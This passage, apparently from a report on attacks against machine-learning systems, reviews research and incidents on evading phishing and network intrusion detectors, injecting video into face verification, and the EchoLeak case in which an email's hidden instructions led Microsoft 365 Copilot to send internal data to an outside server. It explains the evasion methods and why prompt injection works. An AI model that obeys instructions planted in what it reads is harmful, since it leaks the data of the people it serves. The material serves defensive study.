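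Ji and colleagues then altered the logos of 110 brands. Some changes were visible, such as a different colour, and others were small perturbations computed with full knowledge of a model. Both kinds could seriously weaken detectors that compare logos, and perturbations computed for one model also worked against others. Detectors that compare whole screenshots still found phishing pages more reliably but had trouble identifying the imitated brand. A high detection rate can also be misleading, since PhishZoo, one of the older models, caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of the legitimate ones.

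*Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors* (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on PhishIntention and DynaPhish, all of them the researchers' own. PhishIntention looks for a familiar logo and a request for credentials. DynaPhish builds on it by searching Google for logos missing from its list and entering made-up credentials to see whether a page accepts them. The attacks reduced recall, the share of phishing pages that a detector catches, to between 3% and 33%.

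Earlier tests had suggested that these detectors could resist such attacks. The detectors' designers had replaced a smooth calculation inside the networks with one that rounds its results into steps. A small change to the input then often leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. But the network still makes the same kinds of mistake, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can estimate a useful gradient in another way. Roh and colleagues used this adaptive attack to fool the individual models in 84% to 96% of cases, compared with almost none in the earlier tests.

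Most of their attacks assumed that the attacker knew the models' parameters, which is realistic for detectors with public code but less so for a company's private one. They also tested a black-box attack that masks the logo, a tactic used on three pages in the 2022 sample. Slightly blurring each screenshot before analysis made the computed attacks less successful without harming ordinary performance, because it smooths away fine perturbations. Blurring would probably do little against an attacker who leaves the logo out.

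Yuan, Rado and colleagues found a weakness that attackers can exploit without using gradients or changing the finished page. PhishIntention takes its screenshot after two seconds, while an average web page needs about seven to load. If the logo appears gradually, the screenshot may contain only part of it. The researchers made 880 altered versions of real phishing pages and tested them on four detectors. With only a quarter of the logo visible, detection by PhishIntention and a related model, Phishpedia, fell from 100% to zero. The initial rate was 100% because the researchers had selected pages that PhishIntention already caught. A newer detector, PhishLLM, still caught 30%.

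This study also tested the researchers' own attacks, but criminals use timing too. The security company Bolster describes phishing sites aimed at a large American insurer's customers that used timers and CAPTCHAs to show automated visitors a blank page. Victims weren't asked for a password on the first page they opened, because the theft took place on a later page. Bolster sells protection against such sites and its account covers one client, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

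### Fooling the detector and the visitor

Unlike a malware file, a phishing page has to convince a person after it gets past the detector. This rules out some changes that would easily fool a model. Six of the 100 pages in the 2022 sample had neither a logo nor a company name, which probably made some visitors suspicious. In the cost model, leaving these out raises *p* and lowers *q*.

Researchers have tested how people respond to phishing pages that evade detectors. In one experiment, 126 participants, who had not been warned to look for phishing, saw pages that had evaded a security company's deep-learning detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, describes a larger experiment with 470 participants. According to Ji and colleagues, its results showed that altered pages threaten both users and detectors. People and models rely on different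 details, so an attacker can look for changes that affect only the model.

*I can't recognize (yet)*, the study of delayed logos, included an experiment with 247 people. Participants generally noticed something unusual when parts of a page took more than three seconds to load, and they trusted 70% of the altered pages. If a detector takes its screenshot after two seconds, an attacker therefore has about one more second to finish loading the logo before the delay seems odd. A detector that waited longer would force attackers to use delays that more people notice, but it would also leave visitors unprotected for longer. The researchers instead built a browser extension that looks for signs of deliberate delay on the user's computer.

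### What finished pages can't show

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports, as its authors acknowledge. A finished page rarely shows how someone made it. A blurred logo could come from a person who tried one setting in an image editor, or from a program that tried hundreds and kept the one that worked. Apruzzese and colleagues write that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker, and they conclude that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet". They argue instead that someone with an easy method that works would not choose a more demanding one. That is a reasonable inference about most phishers, but the study didn't observe anyone making the choice.

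*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of any concrete case of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, and argues that most defences against such attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit. The lack of known cases supports this argument only if someone would have noticed the attacks, and a security company that checks uncertain pages by eye might not notice them.

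An attacker can also use an algorithm that doesn't compute gradients. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) presents a program that repeatedly changes a phishing page's HTML and uses the detector's responses to choose the next change. The researchers devised this attack themselves, and it needed no knowledge of the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues similarly noted that random trials could replace the gradient in an attack on Gmail's file-type model. Some phishers may therefore be running automated searches, even if none has computed a gradient.

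Cheap tactics may also be enough only because detectors are weak. Suppose the detector in the cost model learns to recognise blurred logos, and *p* for the blurred page falls from 40% to 5%. The profit drops from $280 to about $18, less than for an unaltered copy, and the shared optimisation tool looks much more attractive. But the attacker could also try another cheap tactic, such as delaying the logo. Better detectors would push attackers towards optimisation only after the cheap tactics had run out, and the 2026 results suggest they haven't yet.

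Apruzzese and colleagues would probably answer that a company should still deal with low-effort tactics first, because those are the attacks it faces. They also think it is appropriate for researchers to test systems against an attacker with perfect knowledge, and they accept that powerful attackers may turn to these models in future.

They also call for forensic methods to identify how an attacker made an adversarial example. Seized phishing tools would be direct evidence, and a detector's logs might show an automated search as a long series of nearly identical pages. But if the attacker ran the search on a copy of the detector, the logs would contain only the finished page.

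## Network intrusion detectors: attacks known from the laboratory

A network intrusion detector watches traffic for signs of an attack, such as password guessing, a scan for open services or a stolen file leaving the network. As with antivirus products, some detectors look for signatures of known attacks, while others use a model trained on past traffic. Almost all the evidence about evading network detectors comes from researchers' experiments, whereas criminals' own phishing pages show how they try to fool web-page detectors.

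### From packets to features

Data crosses a network in packets. Many detectors group packets into flows, each of which is one exchange between two computers, such as a laptop and a web server. Software summarises each flow as a list of numerical features: how long it lasted, how many packets and bytes went in each direction, and how many went per second. The model scores these features, and the detector flags the flow if the score is too high. The summary leaves out the packets' contents, so the method is fast and works on encrypted traffic.

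*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts common traffic features by how much control an attacker has over them. An attacker can choose the duration of a flow and how many packets and bytes to send, and these choices change the totals and rates. The attacker can't choose how many packets and bytes come back, and the paper also treats the protocol and port numbers as fixed.

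Suppose an intruder sends a stolen file in 10 packets of 500 bytes, and the detector treats large outgoing packets as suspicious. The intruder adds 10 packets of 100 bytes to lower the average size.

| Feature | Original flow | Packets added within the same 2 seconds | All packets spread over 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| Packets sent | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Bytes sent | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
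| Average packet size | 500 bytes | 300 bytes | 300 bytes |
| Packets per second | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The average falls to 300 bytes as intended, but the packet rate doubles, which may itself look suspicious. Sending everything more slowly restores the packet rate but changes the duration and the byte rate. An algorithm working in feature space might set the average to 300 bytes and leave everything else unchanged. No such flow exists, because 10 packets averaging 300 bytes hold only 3,000 bytes, which is less than the original total.

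elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, call these unintended changes "collateral damage". They can push the model's score in either direction. The traffic also still has to carry out the attack. A short delay hardly matters to someone stealing a file, but a flood meant to overwhelm a server fails if its packets arrive too slowly.

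### What an attacker would need to know and control

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) concludes that, because of constraints like these, most published attacks would not work outside the laboratory. The study first appeared in 2023 under another title and was revised in March 2026. It includes an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the conditions needed to reach it.

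One branch of the tree covers attacks that change the features directly, which is the approach most research takes. The attacker would need access to the detector's internal data, which outsiders don't have. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that someone with that much control over the system could disguise an attack by trial and error, without using gradients.

The other branch covers attacks that alter packets. These attacks are more realistic because attackers control the packets they send, but they still have to work out which features the detector computes and how it scales them. They then have to craft packets that produce the desired features, remain valid and still do harm. To learn how the model responds, they would have to query it, but a detector normally sends its alerts to the company's security staff, not the sender.

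elShehaby and Matrawy found three approaches in the literature that they consider close to practical, each with a drawback. Blind changes, such as random padding, require no knowledge of the model, but they can make an attack easier to detect. An attacker can also infer the detector's reactions from indirect signs such as response times, as in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025). These signs also vary with network load, and prolonged probing could expose the attacker. Finally, an attacker can train a substitute model and attempt a transfer attack. The example that elShehaby and Matrawy examined assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

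Blind padding gave very uneven results when elShehaby and Matrawy reran a published version of it for their study of features. The attack altered real packets in recorded traffic and used no feedback. It never evaded a random forest, which combines many decision trees, or an ordinary neural network. Against a convolutional neural network, it succeeded in 38.4% of attempts over UDP but never over TCP (these are the internet's two main transport protocols). Against a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, it succeeded in 39.4% of attempts over UDP and 22.5% over TCP. An intruder who doesn't know which model a company uses can't tell which of these results to expect. This matters less to someone who controls infected computers in many companies and needs to evade only some of the detectors.

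The study also tested a defence that removes the features a sender can easily change. Padding then never worked against any of the four models. This was almost guaranteed, since changing packet sizes can't affect a detector that ignores them. The detectors also barely lost accuracy, which is a more informative result. On another public dataset, a neural network's accuracy fell only from 98.83% to 98.79%. The loss may be larger on real networks, because models tend to score nearly perfectly on these datasets with or without the removed features.

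### The effect of retraining

Companies may retrain a detector regularly as normal traffic changes, so an attacker's knowledge of the model can go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with detectors based on a neural network, a convolutional network and a support vector machine. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of ordinary and malicious traffic divided by day. For each day in the dataset, they retrained the detectors on a random sample of traffic from that day and earlier ones, without adding adversarial examples.

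They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model on the first day, including its gradients, and let the attacker change features directly. The simplest of their three attacks, the fast gradient sign method, computes

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇*J*)

where *J* is the model's error and ε sets the size of the change. The attack moves every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the error. The other two attacks, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, repeat this in smaller steps, and the latter begins from a random point near the original.

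The researchers used the first day's gradients to attack that day's detectors and the versions retrained one and two days later. The attacks lowered accuracy from over 99% to between 15% and 84% on the first day. After one or two rounds of retraining, accuracy was back to about 93% or higher in every test. The table gives recall (the share of malicious traffic that the detector caught) under projected gradient descent.

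| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Recall, the share of attacks a detector catches, is more relevant to an intrusion than accuracy. The researchers altered harmless traffic as well as malicious traffic, so some of the lost accuracy comes from false alarms, which an intruder has no reason to cause. Under projected gradient descent, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58.4%, but it still caught 92% of the attacks.

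Retraining helped, but after two rounds the neural network still missed about one altered attack in seven, compared with almost none before the attacks were altered. That may be enough for an intruder who can try several times. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of newer data from that of having a different model. Retraining from a different random start had also weakened transfer attacks on Gmail's file-type model.

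The test covered three days and one dataset, and the attacker never updated the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately chose an unrealistically powerful attacker, reasoning that if basic retraining can weaken that attack, it should also help against a more limited attacker. But this doesn't hold for every limited attacker, since they acknowledge that retraining would probably have little effect on blind padding, which doesn't depend on the model's gradients.

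### The case for simpler detectors

In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, by the same researchers, tested whether a detector's design could make it resistant without any added defence. It evaluated about 2,200 neural network configurations against the same three attacks, using a corrected version of the same 2018 dataset. The networks had one to five hidden layers (the layers of calculation between input and output) and used 12 to 123 features. They also varied in activation function, which each unit applies to its result, and in dropout, which switches off random units during training.

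Attacks generally succeeded more often against deeper networks and against networks with more features, but at some attack strengths networks with 12 features were easier to fool than those with 30. Dropout made little difference. The ReLU activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, gave much better results than two smoother alternatives.

The recommended design has one hidden layer, uses about 30 features and has ReLU as its activation function. The researchers compared it with networks of four and five hidden layers that used all the features and had undergone adversarial training. At ε = 0.5, which moves each numerical feature by half its standard deviation, attacks on the simple network succeeded less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than 50% of the time against one of the deeper ReLU networks, more than 60% against the other, and nearly always against the deeper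 networks with smoother activation functions. The simple network also trained in about 8 seconds and detected ordinary attacks almost perfectly.

This is a good reason to try a small model first, but a weaker argument against adversarial training. The simple network differed from the others in depth and number of features as well as in training, and the comparison didn't include a simple network with adversarial training. In elShehaby and Matrawy's study of features, adversarial training reduced the success of one gradient attack from 60% to 4%. The test also favours models with few features, because an attacker who can change every feature by ε can make about four times as many changes to a model with 123 features as to one with 30.

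ReLU's advantage may be smaller than it appears. The paper attributes it to gradient masking, because ReLU's slope is exactly zero for negative inputs, which hides from the attacker how a change would affect the result. Roh and colleagues used an adaptive attack to get past a similar protection in phishing detectors, but the May 2026 experiments include no such attack.

elShehaby and Matrawy consider blind changes a more practical threat than gradient attacks. However, they didn't test blind changes on the simple network, so its resistance to the attack they take most seriously is unknown.

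### Attacks that alter real traffic

Researchers have tried for years to alter network traffic itself rather than just the features a detector computes from it. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) claimed the first practical attack that altered traffic without full knowledge of the detector. Converting altered features into packets remains difficult. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that saving adversarial examples as packet recordings and reading them back weakened or erased their effect. According to *PLAA* (2026), even methods that keep the features realistic often fail to evade the detector or to preserve the purpose of the original attack.

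The best evidence that evasion could be practical comes from NetMasquerade, a system that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. It sends real packets, and the only feedback it needs is whether the detector blocked them. The researchers first trained a network similar to a language model on more than a million ordinary flows to learn which packet sizes and delays usually occur together. A second program learns from the detector's responses where to change a delay or insert a dummy packet, and the first network fills in realistic values. NetMasquerade makes at most 10 changes to a flow and leaves the contents of the original packets unchanged.

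Liu and colleagues tested NetMasquerade on 12 kinds of attack, including scans, floods, botnet traffic and attacks on websites, against six detectors from published research. On average, 96.65% of the malicious flows escaped detection. The rate was lowest, at about 75%, for spam against one detector. Defences that limit the effect of small changes in feature space didn't help much, because one inserted packet can change many features greatly.

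NetMasquerade's success conflicts with the claim that outsiders can't query a detector, because the researchers assume different kinds of detector. elShehaby and Matrawy describe one that sends alerts to staff. Liu and colleagues assume one that sits in the path of the traffic and drops malicious packets, so a sender can learn the verdict from whether a reply arrives. They argue that such systems often drop packets without blocking the sender's address, which many legitimate users might share. With 1,000 test flows against one detector, NetMasquerade reached about 89% of its eventual success rate. A detector that only raises alerts would not reveal its verdicts this way, and one that blocks repeat offenders would make the verdicts harder to collect.

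Daily retraining might not stop this attack either. NetMasquerade usually finished learning about a detector within an hour, which would leave the attacker most of the day to use the result. But Liu and colleagues didn't test it against a detector that changes. They suggest that defenders vary the model at random so that the attacker has no fixed target.

The 96.65% figure measures how many flows escaped detection, not whether the attacks still worked. Liu and colleagues replayed recorded attacks and checked their effectiveness for only two kinds of flood, whose sending rates were almost the same after the changes. They assumed the other attacks still worked because the packets' contents were intact. That is reasonable for a malicious web request, which does the same thing if it arrives slightly later, but they didn't show that an altered attack had compromised a computer. They also didn't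 test a commercial product.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes a way to evade detectors without querying them, by changing only the timing of packets. It targets detectors for industrial networks, which often compute features over fixed periods. Suppose a detector flags any 10-second period with more than 10 packets, and an attack sends 12 packets in one period and 4 in the next. If the attacker slightly delays the last three packets of the first period so that they fall in the second, the counts become 9 and 7, and the detector flags neither period. The contents and order of the packets stay the same, but the attacker has to estimate when each period begins and how long it lasts. The method reduced detection for flows with enough packets but had almost no effect on others. An attack that could query the detector succeeded more often.

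### Why a real case would be hard to recognise

None of these studies names an intrusion publicly attributed to adversarial evasion of a network detector, and none of the five real incidents in the ATLAS record on model evasion involves such a detector. This is weak evidence that such intrusions don't happen, because a successful evasion produces no alert. If investigators do discover the break-in, they may find only that the detector classified the traffic as normal. That doesn't show that the attacker disguised the traffic, because detectors also miss undisguised attacks.

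Investigators may learn little from the altered traffic itself, because delays and padding also occur in ordinary traffic, and an intruder might scan slowly only to avoid a traditional alarm that counts connections. With phishing, an analyst can compare a blurred logo with the brand's real one, but a network flow usually has no known original. To show that the changes caused the error, investigators would need the attacker's tools or an unaltered version of the attack. They would then have to run both the altered and unaltered versions through the model in use at the time, which no longer exists if the company retrains its detector every day and doesn't keep old versions.

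Researchers who arrange the attacks themselves can tell which traffic is malicious. *IDSMorph* (2026) describes a test on a research organisation's network in which malicious traffic was identified from the known times and addresses of the attacks, and the attackers checked every label. A company investigating a real break-in has no such record, so it may not know which traffic its detector should have flagged.

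## Face verification fooled by injected video

Fraud through a face check tends to leave clearer evidence than evasion of a network detector. In Shanghai, a prosecution for fake tax invoices led to a group that specialised in beating face checks, and a suspect described its method. The suspect's account is more direct evidence of a method than the finished pages in the phishing studies.

### Matching a face and detecting a live person

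Banks and government offices use remote face verification to confirm who is using a phone or computer. Banks often use it as part of "know your customer" (KYC) checks on people who open accounts. The user films their face, and the system makes two checks.

The matching check compares the face with a picture of the enrolled person, for example from an identity card, and the system accepts the face if the two pictures are similar enough. Phishing detectors compare logos in much the same way.

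A photograph of the right person would pass this check, so a liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. Passive liveness detection examines the footage for traces of a fake, such as the flatness of paper or the glare of a screen. Active liveness detection asks the user to do something, such as blink or nod.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a false face to a working camera. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government employees in Wenzhou who used printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with other video, so nobody has to appear in front of the camera. The video can be a recording, a live face swap or a complete fabrication, according to Biometric Update's *Here's the newest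 camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition*.

Injection suits remote verification because the check runs on the fraudster's own phone, which lets them control both the camera and the software that passes its pictures to the bank's app. At a branch, the bank controls the camera. Injected video also lacks the paper edges and screen glare that give away many presentation attacks.

### The Shanghai tax-invoice fraud

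Lan Tianming (2021), a reporter for the *Xinhua Daily Telegraph*, gives the fullest account of the fraud in *"Face-Recognition Cracking" Has Become an Underground Industry*. The sellers of fake invoices needed shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business. They registered these companies through a government platform, where the crucial step was a face check of the person registering.

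Members of the group who specialised in face checks bought high-definition photographs and identity card details for 30 yuan (about $4.60) per person. They used an app that animates photographs to make each person appear to nod, shake their head, blink and open their mouth, and supplied the video to the platform through a modified phone. The suspect said that the phone's camera did not start during the check and that the system accepted the prepared video as live footage.

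The group also beat the face check in an app that manages electronic business licences. It downloaded a company's licence and added a clerk's identity to it. The invoice sellers then used the licence as that clerk, so the false face gave them both an account and the ability to act for a company.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue records the fraud as a camera hijack attack. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, which reproduces the record, describes "privileged access" to the tax system. The phrase is somewhat misleading because, in Lan's account, the group registered companies and used their licences, as a real founder or clerk could. The group did not need an administrator's powers to issue false invoices.

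Some retellings also confuse the value of the invoices with losses or the fraudsters' earnings. Lan reports that the invoices totalled more than 500 million yuan, including tax, which South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converts to $76.2 million. A fact sheet by MITRE (2023) instead refers to losses of over $77 million, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, says the fraudsters collected $77 million. But the seller of a fake invoice collects a fee, not the amount printed on it. If the group had charged its clients 2%, for example, it would have earned about 10 million yuan. The South China Morning Post puts the earnings only at "millions of yuan".

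According to the South China Morning Post, prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. Later that year, *Hongkou Prosecutors Report a New Type of Personal-Information Crime* (Yuan Wei, 2021) reported that the people who beat the face checks had faced criminal liability for infringing citizens' personal information. They had also beaten face checks for other clients, on apps for payments, security and everyday purchases.

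### Which check failed

AVID's classification of the attack as an adversarial example fits only part of what happened. The matching model compared a video of the victim's face with the victim's picture and correctly found that they matched. The failure was in the liveness check, which accepted an animated photograph as a living person.

The liveness check failed partly because the group could predict it. If a system always asks for the same few movements, a fraudster can prepare a clip of each. A random sequence is harder to prepare for, but a fraudster can respond to it with a live face swap, making the movements themselves while software puts the victim's face over their own.

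iProov, a company that sells face verification, demonstrated such an attack in a test that ATLAS dates to October 2024. Its team gathered identity data and high-definition pictures of the targets, and drew on open-source tools, according to SecurityBrief. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* describes how the team replaced the phone's camera feed with the face-swapped video and authenticated itself as the victim. The attack got past both passive and active liveness checks, as PromptRiskDB notes in its summary. iProov has a commercial interest in showing that other systems are vulnerable, and a successful demonstration doesn't tell a bank how often the attack would work against its own system.

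### Stealing faces with malware

The Shanghai group had to work from still photographs. In February 2024, the security company Group-IB reported malware that collects fresh face data directly from victims. Help Net Security's *iOS users beware* (2024) describes GoldPickaxe, an iPhone trojan (malware disguised as a useful app) that steals facial recognition data and identity documents and intercepts text messages. Group-IB attributed it to a Chinese-speaking group it calls GoldFactory, and also found an Android version. The criminals use face-swapping services to put the victim's face over their own.

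Besides checking the face, a bank may text the customer a code, expecting that a fraudster who has stolen images of the customer's face won't have the customer's phone. But malware on that phone can give the fraudster the images, the identity document and the code, so the code adds little protection.

The evidence that criminals used GoldPickaxe to enter bank accounts is weaker than the evidence in the Shanghai case. Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC* cites the case of a Vietnamese victim who completed a face scan requested by a malicious app and then lost money. This suggests that the criminals used the scan, but it doesn't establish that a deepfake passed the bank's check.

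On 21 July 2026, the Bangladeshi government's computer incident response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, warned banks, regulators and digital identity operators about an "active resurgence" of the malware. Its *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026) describes a more advanced Android version, which criminals spread through phishing websites that imitate a video-streaming service.

Fraudsters may be able to pay for help creating fake face-check videos. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reports that a Guangzhou court case ended in prison sentences and fines for people who sold personal information and used AI to help customers create such videos.

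### MITRE's test with an optimised pattern

In an authorised test, MITRE's own team used a different method to attack a commercial face identification service. Unlike a verification system, which checks whether a face belongs to one claimed person, an identification service picks a person from a list. The team tried to make the service mistake one person for another without showing it the other person's face.

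Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of MITRE's early write-ups, lists the steps. The team used a valid account to learn which identities the service could recognise. It then built a substitute model from open-source data and used it to design a pattern that would work in the physical world. When the team submitted images containing the pattern to the real service, the service returned the false identity the team had chosen. This was a transfer attack, like the ones on Kaspersky's malware detector and Gmail's file-type model.

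A physical pattern has to work when the angle, distance and light change. The team therefore used a method called expectation over transformation, which simulates many such conditions and optimises the average result:

choose the pattern δ that maximises the average over *c* of *S*(*c*(*x* + δ), target)

Here *x* is the attacker's face, *c* is a simulated condition such as a tilted head, and *S* is the substitute model's similarity score for the target person. Suppose a face needs a score of 0.60 to pass. One pattern scores 0.95 from the front, 0.25 with the head tilted and 0.15 in dim light, an average of 0.45. Another scores 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, an average of 0.65. The method selects the second pattern, which has the higher average and passes in all three conditions.

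The write-up gives no success rate and mentions no liveness check. RealAI, a Chinese company, claimed a more striking result. It told Lan that its researchers had designed a pair of glasses from a single photograph of a phone's owner, and that someone wearing them had unlocked 19 smartphone models within 15 minutes. The glasses also fooled more than ten financial and government apps. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that adversarial patterns could help criminals.

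### Why criminals inject video

The criminals in the known cases used the victim's face, and no account mentions an optimised pattern. RealAI's product manager, Zhang Xudong, likewise told Lan that most attacks on face recognition at the time used a fake to fool the liveness check, though he saw a growing threat from adversarial examples.

Injecting a video is cheap and requires no knowledge of the matching model. Lan found online groups of 100 to 300 members that discussed ways to beat face checks. One seller offered a modified phone for 1,650 yuan and claimed it would get past the face check in any app installed on it. A fraudster who used the phone for 100 accounts and paid 30 yuan for each identity would spend 46.5 yuan (about $7) per account. The suspects in the invoice case charged between 25 and 300 yuan for each face check they beat. An employee could reportedly pay a hacker 30 yuan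 a month to fake attendance checks.

Making an optimised pattern requires a substitute model and some skill, and the pattern may still fail. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. Retraining the model can also make a pattern useless, but the victim's picture will still match the victim's face.

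Raff and colleagues also object that a printed pattern worn on a hat to avoid recognition would attract attention. This matters less in a remote check, where no guard is watching. But hiding one's identity doesn't help someone get into another person's account, because a verifier rejects faces it can't recognise.

As with phishing pages, a shared tool could make these attacks easier. Zhang warned that face recognition products use a few similar methods, so one free program might work against many of them.

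### What a stricter threshold can do

The operator of a face check has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold admits fewer impostors but rejects more genuine users, for example because of poor light or an old photograph.

Suppose similarity scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10. Strangers who show their own faces score 0.30 on average against the victim's picture, and genuine users score 0.80. Videos made from a photograph of the victim average 0.75, slightly below genuine users' scores because the animation distorts the face. The table shows the results of the matching check alone.

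| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Genuine users rejected | Injected videos accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.003% | 15.9% | 69.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 stops nearly all the strangers who got through before. It barely affects the injected videos, because they show the genuine user's face. At 0.70, the system turns away almost one in six genuine users and still accepts most of the videos.

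An attack also has to pass the liveness check. If the two results are independent, the probability that an injected video gets through is

*m* × *l*

where *m* is the probability that it passes the matching check and *l* the probability that it passes the liveness check. With a threshold of 0.60 and an *l* of 5%, about 4.7% of the videos get through. Halving *l* reduces this to 2.3%, while raising the matching threshold to 0.70 only reduces it to 3.5%. Better liveness detection is therefore the more useful improvement, but a liveness check has a threshold of its own and can also reject genuine users.

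It is hard to keep both false acceptances and false rejections low. In a 2025 US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) test of seven systems for validating identity documents, one met the target for false acceptances and a different one met the target for false rejections, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The test covered documents rather than faces, but face checks involve the same trade-off between the two errors.

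### Independent tests of liveness detection

The same DHS programme also tested liveness detection, with much better results. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the programme evaluated six active and 12 passive systems, and the best let no attacks through. A system with that score might still be fooled. If it was tested with 300 attacks and stopped them all, for example, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 1%.

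The results also don't measure how well these systems detect injected video. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* reports that this part of the programme dealt with presentation attacks. A detector that recognises every mask and screen could still accept a video that bypassed the camera.

There is much less public evidence on injected video. Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, evaluated iProov's injection detector and passed it at "Level 2 (High)", according to a news item on Biometric Update's *China's Supreme Court releases facial recognition violation cases in crackdown*. The product met the laboratory's standard, but without error rates a bank can't compare it with other products or calculate how many genuine customers it would reject.

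### Checking where the video came from

A perfect deepfake would look exactly like a genuine recording, so no model could reject it from the picture alone. The system also needs evidence that the video came from a real camera. *Virtual camera detection* describes a model, trained on metadata from genuine sessions, that checks how the camera behaves instead of what the video shows. The researchers report that it identified injection attempts in their own tests. But a fraudster who controls the phone may be able to evade this model too by imitating a real camera's metadata.

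Security built into the phone would be harder to imitate. Cao Liang, a security expert at the technology company H3C, suggested to Lan that manufacturers include a module that prevents attackers from bypassing or hijacking the camera. In a stronger version, the verification service sends the phone a random number, and protected hardware attached to the camera signs each picture together with that number. The service can then reject video that lacks a valid signature or was signed in an earlier session. Zhang also recommended blocking phone emulators (programs that imitate a phone on a computer) and supporting 3D face recognition.

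Protection has to cover the app as well as the camera, because an attacker may be able to replace the face data after the app receives it. Many banks build their apps with ready-made face recognition kits. *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023), a study of such kits, found that financial apps were their main users and that most of these apps included insecure kits.

A fraudster who can't inject video could still play a deepfake on a screen and point a genuine camera at it. The camera would sign the pictures correctly, so the system would still need liveness detection. But this would be a presentation attack, which the best detectors in the DHS test stopped every time.

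## EchoLeak: an email that gave orders to Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker who can get instructions to an AI assistant doesn't need to impersonate anyone, because the assistant already works under an employee's login. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, send a company's internal data to an outside server. They called this indirect prompt injection EchoLeak and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

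### Instructions and data in one stream

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software assembles a prompt for the language model. It joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's question and any relevant documents into one text, and splits the text into tokens. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, by estimating

*P*(next token | instructions + question + documents + answer so far)

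The plus signs mean that one text follows another. The model has no separate input for commands, so a sentence in a document can change the estimate just as a sentence from the developer can. A model normally does what the developer and the user ask because its training made such answers probable. If a document contains something that looks like a request, an answer that fulfils it can become probable too.

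Developers can put markers around outside text and train models to give that text less authority. This makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but it still can, because the markers are also tokens.

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting in the name a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name may get the database to return every customer's record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a complete command with an empty slot, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the slot, so the database never treats that text as a command.

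In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by keeping data separate from instructions, but a language model has no such separation. Engineers who expect an equivalent may rely on a filter that can't provide one. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

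Designers should therefore expect some injections to succeed and should limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, it may be a poor use for a language model. He notes that SQL injection became rare in websites only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications, and he warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if they ignore prompt injection.

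### From an inbox to an outside server

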